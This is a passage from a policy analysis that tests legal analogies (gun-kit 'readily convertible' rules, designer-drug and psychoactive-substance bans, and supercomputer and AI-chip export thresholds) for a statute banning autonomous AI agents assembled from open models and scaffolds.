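Other courts have upheld the word "readily" in the machinegun definition, in decisions going back at least to 1973 that ATF cited when it issued the rule. But Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, quotes Halbrook on a 1998 appeals decision that found "may be readily assembled" too vague in a city's assault weapons ban. O'Connor is a single trial judge, so his ruling is modest evidence of what higher courts would do. But he objected to a test that listed eight factors, and neither S.2938 nor the Sanders–Casar summary lists any.

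### The eight factors and the example agent

Suppose a court used ATF's factors to decide whether someone can "easily" turn one capped open-weight model into the example agent, which also includes two other models, a scaffold and a server.

| Factor | What it asks | From one model to the example agent | Does it suggest "easily"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the work take? | Probably hours with a published scaffold, months with a new design | Yes, if a good scaffold exists |
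| Ease | How difficult is it? | Installation is simple; getting reliable results on long tasks is not | Partly |
| Expertise | What skills does it require? | Ordinary programming, with help from AI coding tools | Mostly |
| Equipment | What tools does it require? | A server with eight H100 chips | Only if renting counts |
| Availability of parts | Can a person get whatever is missing? | The other models and many scaffolds are free downloads | Yes |
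| Expense | What does it cost? | The software is free; the server is very expensive to buy but cheap to rent for a day | Only if renting counts |
| Scope | How much must the original item change? | The model's weights stay the same | Yes |
| Feasibility | Could the work ruin the item? | No, the owner can delete the scaffold and start again | Yes |

Most of the factors favour coverage, some more strongly than they do for a gun kit. A failed scaffold wastes only time, while a mistake with a kit may ruin a part. The need for a server is the best argument against coverage, but it is weak because companies rent out such machines by the hour.

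The table also shows why O'Connor was dissatisfied. The list does not rank its factors, so a court could find the model legal by giving most weight to the skill needed to make an agent reliable, or banned by giving most weight to the availability of parts.

A more serious problem is that ATF's factors do not include how well the finished product works. Because a gun either fires or doesn't, they need to measure only how much work remains. Joining three models with a free scaffold will nearly always produce an agent of some kind, but the ban applies only to one that reaches a specified level of capability. Turning a mediocre agent into a prohibited one might be trivial, as when a change of harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. It might also take months, or be impossible with those models. A court could determine how easily someone could reach the prohibited level only by having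 somebody try.

ATF's 21-minute trial suggests how to do this. An examiner could give the model to a competent programmer who had never worked with it, allow a fixed number of days and a fixed budget, and test the resulting agent. The examiner would then have evidence about a real system instead of a guess about a typical one. The result would still depend on the programmer, so the examiner would need to run more than one trial, and failure would show only that those programmers had not succeeded.

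### A clause that covers too much or too little

If adding a free scaffold counts as easy, a readiness clause covers every general model that would become a prohibited agent with one. A court could avoid that result by reading "easily" strictly, as the judges did with smartphones. But then the parts of the example agent would stay legal until someone connected them.

The first outcome depends on the capability level at which the ban applies. If only a system that outperforms people at most tasks is illegal, an ordinary open-weight model stays legal, because no available scaffold can raise it to that level. The difficulty arises when capped models become good enough that ordinary assembly produces a banned agent, which is the situation the clause is meant to cover. Some supporters of a ban would accept the consequence, and might say that a model is too dangerous to publish if a free download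 can turn it into something too dangerous to permit. That position is coherent, but it turns a ban on agents into a ban on capable models. A legislature that wants this should say so openly rather than leave a court to infer it from the word "easily".

Under the second outcome, the ban still covers the finished agent, and the government loses only the chance to act earlier. An owner could not escape the ban by deleting the scaffold before an inspection and reinstalling it afterwards. Even the plaintiffs in 2025 conceded that a disassembled gun is a weapon, because all its parts are there and an ordinary person can quickly put them together. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that its owner had temporarily taken apart.

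The hardest case is therefore a single general-purpose model that nobody has yet built into anything. The Thompson/Center decision is a good reason to leave such a model out of the definition unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

### Narrowing the clause

The federal definition of a machinegun, quoted in AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026), covers a part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machinegun. It also covers any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled, if one person possesses or controls them all.

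An AI version of the first provision would apply to very little, since models and scaffolds nearly always have other uses. It might cover a small program whose only function is to remove an agent's requests for permission. The second provision would apply to the example agent's owner once the models and the scaffold were on the same server, but not to the publishers of either. Unfortunately, it would also apply to a programmer who keeps a capable model and an ordinary coding agent on one machine but has never connected them. Souter's exception for parts with a lawful use would protect the programmer, but also the owner.

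A requirement of intent separates those two people better than any description of their software. In the passage Knighton quotes, Halbrook suggests that vagueness matters somewhat less when prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew which features brought a weapon within the law, as the Supreme Court required in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Such a requirement would protect the person who uses a model to translate letters. But prosecutors would often struggle to prove what a hobbyist had in mind. Many hobbyists would sincerely say that they wanted a useful assistant and didn't expect it to be so capable, yet their agents would be as dangerous as any others.

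A clause could instead cover only parts distributed together as a kit. A single package containing three models, a scaffold and an installer would be the closest equivalent of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, and its distributor could hardly deny knowing what the parts were for. Sellers of gun parts can try to avoid such a rule by selling the pieces separately, which is somewhat inconvenient for the buyer. Distributing the parts of an AI agent separately would not inconvenience the user, because a scaffold can download the models itself the first time it runs. The clause would have to count such a scaffold as part of a kit, and it would still not cover someone who chose each part independently.

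Marketing is useful evidence of purpose. The 2022 rule, as quoted in a document from the Oregon Legislature, lets ATF consider instructions, tools and marketing materials distributed with an item when classifying it as a frame or receiver. An AI regulator could consider a model's documentation in the same way. But marketing would work badly as the main test. Careful distributors would stop mentioning the prohibited use, while honest companies advertise their models' ability to work independently because customers want it. An exaggerated description might also make a weak agent look illegal.

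An easier improvement could be to name borderline examples in the statute, as Congress did with the starter gun. That one example gave the courts a measure of "readily" that they could still use 57 years later. An AI statute could describe one model and scaffold that count as easily convertible and another pair that do not. Aguirre's appendix already does half of this by listing GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. These examples would become outdated much faster than the starter gun, so an agency would need the power to replace them.

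The legal consequences of a definition matter as much as its wording. The readiness clause in the 1968 Act mainly triggers duties for businesses, which can keep selling kits if they obtain a licence and check their customers. A clause that exposed people to 20 years in prison for having a model on a computer would face much closer scrutiny. It would probably be safest to ban only finished agents and use a readiness clause to impose lighter duties, such as testing and registration, on kit distributors.

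That arrangement would also have the same main gap as the gun rule. According to TechSpot, ATF says that people may still make guns for their own use and generally don't have to add serial numbers unless they are in the business of making guns. The rule regulates kit sellers, but the example agent's owner downloaded its parts for free from several places, so there may be no seller to regulate.

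## Designer drugs: from listed substances to a ban by effect

Drug law regulates ingredients as well as finished products, mostly through list controls, which name each regulated item. Producers usually respond by making something very similar that is not on the list. The United States and Britain have tried several ways to stop this. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 is probably the closest existing law to a capability-based definition, because it bans the supply of nearly any substance that can affect a person's mind, whatever its chemistry.

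### How substitutes follow the list

A precursor is a chemical used to make a drug. Under a 1988 United Nations convention, governments monitor international trade in the precursors listed in its two tables. The International Narcotics Control Board, an independent expert body, assesses new candidates. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, then votes on whether to add them.

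The commission listed two precursors of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, in 2017. Producers moved to other chemicals, so it listed three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. When producers replaced a long-controlled amphetamine precursor, the commission listed the successive substitutes in 2014, 2019 and 2020. The Board calls many such chemicals "designer precursors", because they have no known lawful use and manufacturers make them only to avoid the controls. In 2024 the commission tried to anticipate new substitutes by listing whole families of related amphetamine precursors at once.

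Stricter control of a finished drug can also shift trade to the chemicals used to make it. China banned fentanyl and its close chemical relatives as a class in May 2019. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, Chinese suppliers then sent less finished fentanyl to the United States and more precursors to Mexico, where criminal groups made them into fentanyl. A ban on complete AI agents could similarly lead distributors to publish models and scaffolds separately.

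A list of prohibited AI models would go out of date even faster than a list of drugs. A new drug needs a chemist, a manufacturer and customers willing to try it. Someone with a listed model can retrain it slightly, or merge it with another, and have an unlisted one within a day.

### The analogue rule and what a defendant must know

In 1986 Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act so prosecutors would not have to wait for officials to list each new drug. An analogue is a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal schedules. Prosecutors generally must also show that its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. If the seller intends people to consume the substance, courts treat it as if it were on the strictest schedule.

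This rule would do little against assembled agents. If a regulator listed one very large model as prohibited, the example agent might do everything that model does and still fall outside the rule, because three smaller models joined by a scaffold have a quite different structure. A legislature could drop the structural requirement and keep the comparison of effects. Courts would then have to decide how similar two systems' abilities must be, with one listed model to guide them.

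The analogue rule is more useful for what it shows about how much a defendant must know. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Virginia. Some of his labels said the contents were "not for human consumption". Others named controlled drugs and said the product did not contain them or their analogues. At trial he argued that he had not known the law covered what he sold. The judge told the jury it was enough that McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like a controlled drug's and had meant people to consume it.

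The Supreme Court disagreed in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). It held that the government must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. The government can show that he knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he did not know which substance it was. Or it can show that he knew which analogue he had and the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the 1986 Act. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the judge's mistake had mattered.

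Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a substance's identity should be enough. Anyone who knows that a powder is heroin presumably knows it is illegal, but this isn't true of obscure drugs. He asked readers to say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

His doubt applies strongly to AI agents. An owner who has watched the example agent finish weeks of expert work unaided knows the facts that would make it illegal. Someone who installed it an hour ago knows exactly which models it contains but may not know what they can do together. Prosecutors would have to prove that the second owner knew the law prohibited the agent. A public register of prohibited combinations would make that easier, but it would also bring back a list. A legislature still has a good reason to require knowledge,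 because the Court also said that such a requirement reduces concerns about vagueness.

### Banning a whole class

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, permanently placed "fentanyl-related substances" on the strictest US schedule, replacing a temporary order that had covered the class since 2018. The Act lists the ways a molecule may differ from fentanyl and still belong to the class, so a chemist can tell whether the law covers a new substance without testing its effects.

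That certainty has drawbacks. Critics objected that the class includes substances nobody has studied, some of which may be harmless or even medically useful, and Congress eased the rules for researchers partly for this reason. Producers can also switch to drugs outside the class, such as nitazenes, which are potent opioids from a different chemical family.

Britain also has class-wide definitions, and they need regular updating. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the British government, had reached its sixth addendum on nitazenes and similar opioids by October 2025, according to the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025). The definition of cathinones, a family of stimulants, did not cover some psychoactive members. The government agreed to widen it after asking scientists and industry about legitimate uses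 of the additional substances and finding none, according to a minister's letter, *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD*.

The AI equivalent might be a ban on any software that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its answers. An inspector could apply this ban by reading the code. But it would cover ordinary coding assistants and many harmless projects, and a consultation would find thousands of legitimate uses.

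### A ban by what a substance does

The Psychoactive Substances Act came into force in May 2016. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the Court of Appeal explained that adding drugs to the older Misuse of Drugs Act one at a time was cumbersome and encouraged producers to alter their products to stay ahead of the law. Britain had to control successive generations of synthetic cannabinoids, for example, which imitate cannabis, in 2009, 2013 and 2016.

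The new Act covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state. Producing, supplying or importing one carries up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

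On its own, this definition would cover coffee and beer. The Act therefore exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicinal products and drugs that the older law already controls, with separate exceptions for health care and research. To convict someone of possessing a substance with intent to supply it, prosecutors must also prove that the person knew or suspected it was psychoactive and intended somebody to consume it for that effect. A caterer can therefore keep nitrous oxide (laughing gas) for whipping cream.

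Courts soon had to decide whether the exemptions covered nitrous oxide, which is also an anaesthetic. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reports that judges dismissed two prosecutions in August 2017 because the gas might not be a banned substance. Four people convicted of intending to supply it then tried to appeal. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said that nearly all were for his catering business. The Court of Appeal ruled that the canisters in these cases were illegal. It held that whether something is a medicinal product depends on the circumstances, including how people use it, so canisters with identical contents could be exempt in a hospital and illegal at a music festival.

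In 2018 the same court ruled in *R v Rochester* that nitrous oxide is psychoactive within the meaning of the Act, even if it affects the brain only indirectly. Although the Act's wording had not changed, the ruling means that it now appears to cover alkyl nitrites, known as poppers, which people inhale for a brief high or to relax their muscles during sex. The ACMD had advised in March 2016 that a psychoactive substance must have "a direct action on the brain", which poppers do not. A minister, Karen Bradley, agreed in a letter quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Government Confirms Poppers Will Now Definitely NOT Be Banned*. The ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) recommends an explicit exemption and adds that the council knows of no prosecutions.

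The ruling is encouraging for anyone drafting a ban on assembled agents. The US Supreme Court cleared bump stocks because of how they fired, whereas the British judges looked at the result and treated how it came about as unimportant. Under that approach, an assembler could not escape the ban by arguing that an agent's abilities came from its scaffold and not from its models. But the poppers case shows that a broad definition can make a minister's assurance worthless within three years, so sellers of AI software would want exemptions written into the statute.

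### Shops, users and deaths

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban. Six months after it began, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the new substances and 31 specialist shops that had closed. The National Crime Agency had been watching 104 British websites. Of these, 68 stopped selling and 17 said they had moved to other EU countries. Only three of the remaining 19 were still active in August 2017. The table gives other measures from the review.

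| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 16–59 in the past year, England and Wales | 244,000 (2015/16) | 121,000 (2017/18) |
| Users aged 16–24 in the past year, England and Wales | 162,000 (2015/16) | 70,000 (2017/18) |
| Telephone enquiries to the national poisons service | 464 (year to May 2016) | 143 (year to May 2017) |
| Adults in treatment in prisons and similar settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
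| Deaths involving these substances, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving these substances, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |
| Substances newly identified in Britain | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

The fall in use is large, and the Home Office thinks the Act probably caused it, since overall drug use did not fall. The other figures are harder to interpret. The ban applied everywhere at once, so there is no region to compare against, and poisons enquiries had already fallen from 669 in the year to May 2015. A single sedative, etizolam, accounts for most of the increase in Scottish deaths, and most of those who died had also taken other drugs. Laughing gas remained as popular as before, and in 2023 the government added it to the older list of controlled drugs, which made recreational possession an offence.

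The Act was least successful at stopping substitution. The Home Office review concludes that it had not ended the "game of cat and mouse" between chemists and legislators, though the evidence is limited because laboratories find so few new substances each year. One likely reason is that the older law has harsher penalties, so producers still gain by avoiding its lists. Another is that the market is global and other countries have their own lists. *An evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021) argues that the Act failed to meet any of its main goals, which seems too harsh given the figures for shops and young users. The thesis also says the Home Office claimed that the game had ended, but the Home Office review says the opposite.

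The shops mostly obeyed without much pressure. One police officer said 14 of the 24 in his area had closed before they received a warning letter. Shopkeepers have an address, a business to lose and a name the police can look up. Street dealers took over part of the trade, often selling the drugs in plain bags instead of branded packets.

A ban on autonomous general AI would probably divide people in a similar way. Companies and large model-hosting websites would withdraw what they offer. That would matter a great deal, because most people use whatever is easy to find. The example agent's owner is more like a person who makes a drug at home. The 2016 Act covers production for the producer's own consumption, but the police can enforce this only if they find out about it.

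### How a laboratory proves the effect

Under a ban by effect, somebody has to establish the effect. Before a prosecution under the 2016 Act, a laboratory has to match the seized substance to a reference sample. If government scientists have already tested that substance, they supply a statement and an expert witness. If it is new, the police have to decide whether to pay for tests and continue. Prosecutions in Scotland did not begin until a year after the Act came into force, because the evidence had to meet Scottish rules on corroboration. In England and Wales, 42% of recorded offences went no further because of problems with the evidence or because prosecution was not in the public interest.

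In practice, the ban depends on a growing collection of tested substances. This works because every pure sample of a compound is the same, so one set of tests serves for every later case. Agents vary much more. Two owners might combine the same three models with different tools, memories and instructions, and only one of the agents might reach the prohibited level. An examiner would need to test each agent, and there is no agreed test for autonomy.

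A regulator could reduce the work by testing popular models in popular scaffolds at their usual settings and publishing the results. A court could then treat an exact copy as already tested, but an owner who had changed anything important would be entitled to a new test.

The test also trades off against the exemptions. The 2016 Act's test is only whether a substance has a psychoactive effect at all. That is fairly easy to prove, but it covers so many ordinary products that the Act needs a schedule of exceptions. A ban on AI that outperforms people at most tasks would cover few ordinary products and so would need fewer exceptions, perhaps only for licensed research. But proving how capable a system is would be much harder than proving that a substance has some effect. Of the features that made the drug ban workable, exemptions would be the easiest for an AI ban to copy. Prosecutors could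 in some cases prove that an owner knew how capable an agent was, particularly if the owner had used it for a while, but they would lack an accepted test of capability.

### A ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoids much of the need for such a test by basing its ban on intended purpose. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical and every precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

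The convention also has three schedules of chemicals, which determine the declarations and inspections that apply but do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them because it has so many industrial uses, yet using it as a weapon is illegal. International investigators have found that Syrian government forces did so. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on the schedules either. Governments added that family of chemicals the following year to bring it under inspection, but the convention had already prohibited it as a weapon.

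An AI ban could copy this division between the prohibition and the list. Inspectors would use compute thresholds to decide where to look first, but a system below the thresholds could still be illegal. Aguirre's proposal partly follows this design, since its requirement to report training runs is based on computation but its licensing tier for strong general agents is not. In its highest tier, however, the threshold also limits what is prohibited, which an AI ban should avoid.

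The criterion itself would be much less useful. A factory with tonnes of nerve agent has too much to credibly claim that it is for research. The example AI agent reveals much less about its owner's purpose, because people routinely use very general models for narrow tasks. Supporters of a ban also worry about what such an AI agent might do regardless of its owner's wishes, which a test of intention cannot address.

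### Skills as precursors

ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill borrows the word "precursor" for skills such as hacking and acquiring money. The comparison with chemicals favors the bill in one respect, because skills should be much harder to substitute. A trafficker can replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, but a rule about breaking into computer systems covers every method of doing so, including those nobody has thought of yet.

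An AI agent's capabilities are also much harder to observe than drug precursors. A drug producer uses up precursors and has to buy more, and doubling production takes roughly twice the supply. Each purchase gives the authorities another chance to notice a shipment, and each seizure prevents some production. An agent does not use up its skill at hacking, and every copy has the same skill, so customs officers have no shipments to count. The authorities can find the skill only by testing the system, which requires knowing that the system exists.

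Computing hardware, which the draft treats as a separate kind of precursor, is a closer match because officials can count chips. But chips last for years, so one purchase of eight could support any number of agents. Rented computing time is closer still because customers use it up and providers bill for it by the hour. Those bills would give investigators a record of the example agent only if its owner rented the server, and they would not show what the server was doing.

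## Supercomputer exports: a performance limit and machines built from ordinary parts

The United States has long restricted exports of fast computers, which help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and military aircraft. In 1991 the Commerce Department began basing the limit on calculated performance. Buyers then learned to join ordinary computers, each below the limit, into machines well above it. A definition introduced in 2022 adds up the performance of the parts, so it is probably the closest existing law comes to covering machines assembled from components that are legal to sell separately.

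### The limit that clusters overtook

The department's measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A manufacturer calculated it from a computer's specifications, without running a program. If a computer had several processors, the formula counted the fastest in full and gave the others smaller weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the agency in the department that runs export controls, prints the weights for processors with separate memories and fast connections. They are 0.75 for the second to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. A machine with 100 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each would have a CTP of

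1,000 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 36 × 0.45) = 59,650 MTOPS.

But the formula required this addition only for processors "specially designed to enhance performance by aggregation" or connected by specially designed hardware. A hundred personal computers with the same processors, joined by an ordinary office network, counted as a hundred separate machines of 1,000 MTOPS each.

From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit for military buyers was 2,000. President Clinton raised both limits to 28,000 in August 2000, and by January 2002 the limit had reached 190,000. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains that officials chose 28,000 because manufacturers expected to sell large numbers of computers rated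 at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. They did so even though 47 known military applications ran on computers rated between the previous civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. According to IT World Canada, GAO called a later increase "analytically weak", partly because the powerful machines that were supposed to become common had not.

The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was out of date when it took effect. Engineers had already networked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The parts were on general sale, some of the software was free, and linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such a cluster as a high performance computer, but the licensing system controlled only individual machines. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that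 ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and they were harder to run than to build. Some problems can't be split among computers working side by side, so a limit on single machines could still be useful for those. Assembled agents are likewise easier to set up than to make reliable, and teams of them struggle with work that is hard to divide, as in Minecraft.

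*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer 1998), a study for the government, sets out three conditions for computer export controls to work. Some important security problems must require fast computers, countries of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. Clusters undermined the third condition, which is also the most doubtful one for the example agent.

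### Replacing the formula

GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the system, some of which correspond to choices in an AI statute. One was to rate computers by their score on Linpack, a standard benchmark, which would have been closer to a capability-based definition. But a committee that advised the Commerce Department noted that a computer's score changes with its operating system. An exporter who didn't know which operating system the customer would install could not tell whether the sale needed a licence. The two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra create the same difficulty. Some industry representatives also said that designers would find ways around any benchmark the government chose.

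Officials could also rate a computer with four processor slots and only one processor as if all the slots were full, because the buyer can fill them later. This rule would resemble a readiness clause. Critics replied that buyers could still link several such computers together, and that faster chips might later raise a computer's maximum performance.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts assess the options, and later marked the recommendation as implemented. In 2006 the United States adopted a new formula called adjusted peak performance (APP). The 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, had agreed on it the previous December. APP counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the high-precision kind used in scientific simulations. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors,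 specialized chips that work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). A computer with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine at 0.83.

The new formula excludes clusters. Under its notes, manufacturers do not add up processors connected by local networks, or by any link "implemented by 'software'". The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and it chose to concentrate on the specialized machines it could still control. That choice was sensible, but the same note in an AI statute would exempt the example agent, because software connects its three models.

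The 2006 rule did cover one kind of kit, unassembled electronics that a manufacturer had specially designed to combine into a machine above the limit. It did not cover electronics designed for a product whose largest version stayed under the limit. As with gun kits, this approach works only if the parts have a recognizable purpose.

### AI chips and the connections between them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced limits for AI chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations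 a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give 15,832.

This formula reversed a 2006 decision. The bureau had stopped counting short operations because counting them overstated a computer's value for science by up to a factor of two. But AI models rely heavily on short operations, so a measure that ignored them would have been nearly useless.

The condition on data exchange was a control on assembly, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once and slow connections between the chips make this harder. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept the AI processing speed of its restricted chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the test with a simpler one that did not depend on connection speed. The new test uses total processing performance (TPP), which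 is essentially the old performance figure, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The stricter of its two categories covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The other category covers somewhat weaker chips.

| Nvidia chip | Connections (GB/s) | TPP | Density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
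|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Under | Under |

The density limit helps stop buyers from collecting large numbers of small, efficient chips. Nvidia still designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP only 32 below the nearest threshold. The chip's fast connections, whose speed the new test no longer measured, also made it well suited to combining into larger systems.

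### Adding up a supercomputer

The 2022 rule also defined the supercomputers that people build from such chips. In the text current in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes a supercomputer as a system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second. A "system" is any combination of equipment, parts or software that operate together to perform a function. The parts do not have to match or come from one supplier.

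Suppose a buyer fills a hall with servers like the example agent's, each with eight H100 chips. Each chip peaks at about 67 teraflops in both kinds of arithmetic, counting its specialized circuits.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one server | 8 × 67 teraflops | 0.536 petaflops |
| Servers needed for the 64-bit limit | 100 ÷ 0.536 | 187 (1,496 chips) |
| Servers needed for the 32-bit limit | 200 ÷ 0.536 | 374 (2,992 chips) |
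| Volume of the bureau's example rack | 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet | 104 cubic feet |
| Racks that fit in the permitted volume | 41,600 ÷ 104 | 400 |
| Volume of 187 servers, four to a rack | 47 × 104 | 4,888 cubic feet |

The hall counts as a supercomputer once the buyer installs the 187th server. At that point, the racks take up less than an eighth of the volume. The machine would draw about two megawatts and cost tens of millions of dollars. The example agent's single server has about 0.5% of the required capacity.

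The volume limit stops the definition from treating every connected computer in a country as one machine, but it also creates a loophole. Two halls of 150 servers each, a mile apart, would both be under the limit, and the owner could connect them. Slow connections between the halls would seriously hinder training one large model but would hardly affect an assembled agent like Land's puzzle solver, which makes its attempts separately and compares them at the end.

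GAO warned in 2000 against rating a cluster by multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers, because this ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. The current definition uses very nearly that method. It is still workable because a cluster cannot perform more operations than its processors could perform separately at full speed. The total may therefore overstate a machine's speed, but a machine rated below the threshold cannot exceed it.

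But the definition's choice of arithmetic may be becoming outdated again. Nvidia's newer B200 chip is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but slower at 64-bit. A buyer could therefore assemble considerably more AI capacity from B200s than from H100s before the definition applied.

### What the exporter knows

The definition of a supercomputer matters mainly because of end-use controls, which depend on what a buyer will do with an item and what the exporter knows about that use. The rules do not ban supercomputers as such. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence for many kinds of chips, computers and components if it knows they are for a supercomputer in China or certain other places. This includes parts for maintaining or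 repairing the machine, and many items too weak to exceed the performance limits.

In these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, explains that exporters have to evaluate information available to them in the normal course of business.

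The bureau can also tell a company directly that a sale needs a licence because the items might end up in a supercomputer. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had received such an instruction about the H20, even though the company had kept within every published limit. The government began granting licences for the chip that summer.

One provision on chip factories goes further, requiring a licence to export certain manufacturing equipment if the exporter knows that a factory in China makes chips but does not know whether they are advanced. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the requirement by not finding out.

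An AI statute could copy this design. Models and scaffolds would generally stay legal, but a supplier would need permission to provide them to someone it knew was building a prohibited agent. This would avoid the main problem with a readiness clause, because people could still use a model to translate letters. It would work quite well for companies that rent out chips or sell access to models, since they keep customer records.

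It would work badly for the example agent. The agent's models are free to download, and their publishers don't know who has downloaded them. A publisher may be aware of a high probability that somebody will build a prohibited agent, but the export rule is about where a particular item is going. If a legislature treated that general awareness as knowledge, anyone publishing a sufficiently capable open-weight model would need a licence. The company that sold the server would know little more, because buyers have many lawful reasons to want eight chips.

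### Which strengths would a running cap share?

Aguirre's running cap of 10^20 FLOP per second works much like the supercomputer definition, since computation adds up across chips regardless of who made them. By his estimate, the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Servers with that many chips would draw roughly 130 megawatts and would be hard to hide. His reporting threshold of 10^18 corresponds to about 1,000 chips, two-thirds of the number needed to meet the supercomputer definition. Export officials already work with machines of this size, which is some reason to think regulators could administer the limits.

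The cap would need to specify the type of arithmetic, since an H100 performs about 30 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Multiplying the operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, as the chip rules do, would be reasonable.

It is harder to decide what counts as one system. The export rule uses a physical volume, but Aguirre counts the computation that went into producing an output, wherever it took place. His method would cover the two halls a mile apart if they worked on the same output. It would also avoid treating a data centre that serves a million separate customers as one AI system. However, inspectors would need the operator's records to find out which computations contributed to an output, whereas they can count racks themselves. It might be best to use capacity to choose which operators to inspect, and their records to decide whether they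 have exceeded the cap.

None of this brings the example agent closer to the cap. A single server lacks the size that makes a data centre visible. If regulators lowered the cap far enough to cover eight chips, they would face the problem of the 1990s again. The licence level for civilian buyers in countries like China rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, largely because ordinary computers kept catching up with it.

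### Why capability does not add up

A capability-based definition could cover small machines, but capability has no unit like the petaflop. Three 50-petaflop computers have a combined theoretical capacity of 150 petaflops. Suppose three models each solve half the problems in a test. A scaffold that takes a majority vote succeeds only if at least two models are right, while a scaffold with a judge that always recognizes a right answer succeeds if any model produces one. The results depend on how the models' successes overlap.

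| How the successes overlap | Each model alone | Majority vote | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two are right on 75% of problems, none on the rest | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| All three are right on the same 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All three are right on 25%, exactly one on each of the rest | 50% | 25% | 100% |

In the last row, the same three models score 25% in one scaffold and 100% in the other. The 100% is an upper bound, because no real judge is perfect. Still, an examiner who knew only the models' separate scores could not tell whether combining them would help at all.

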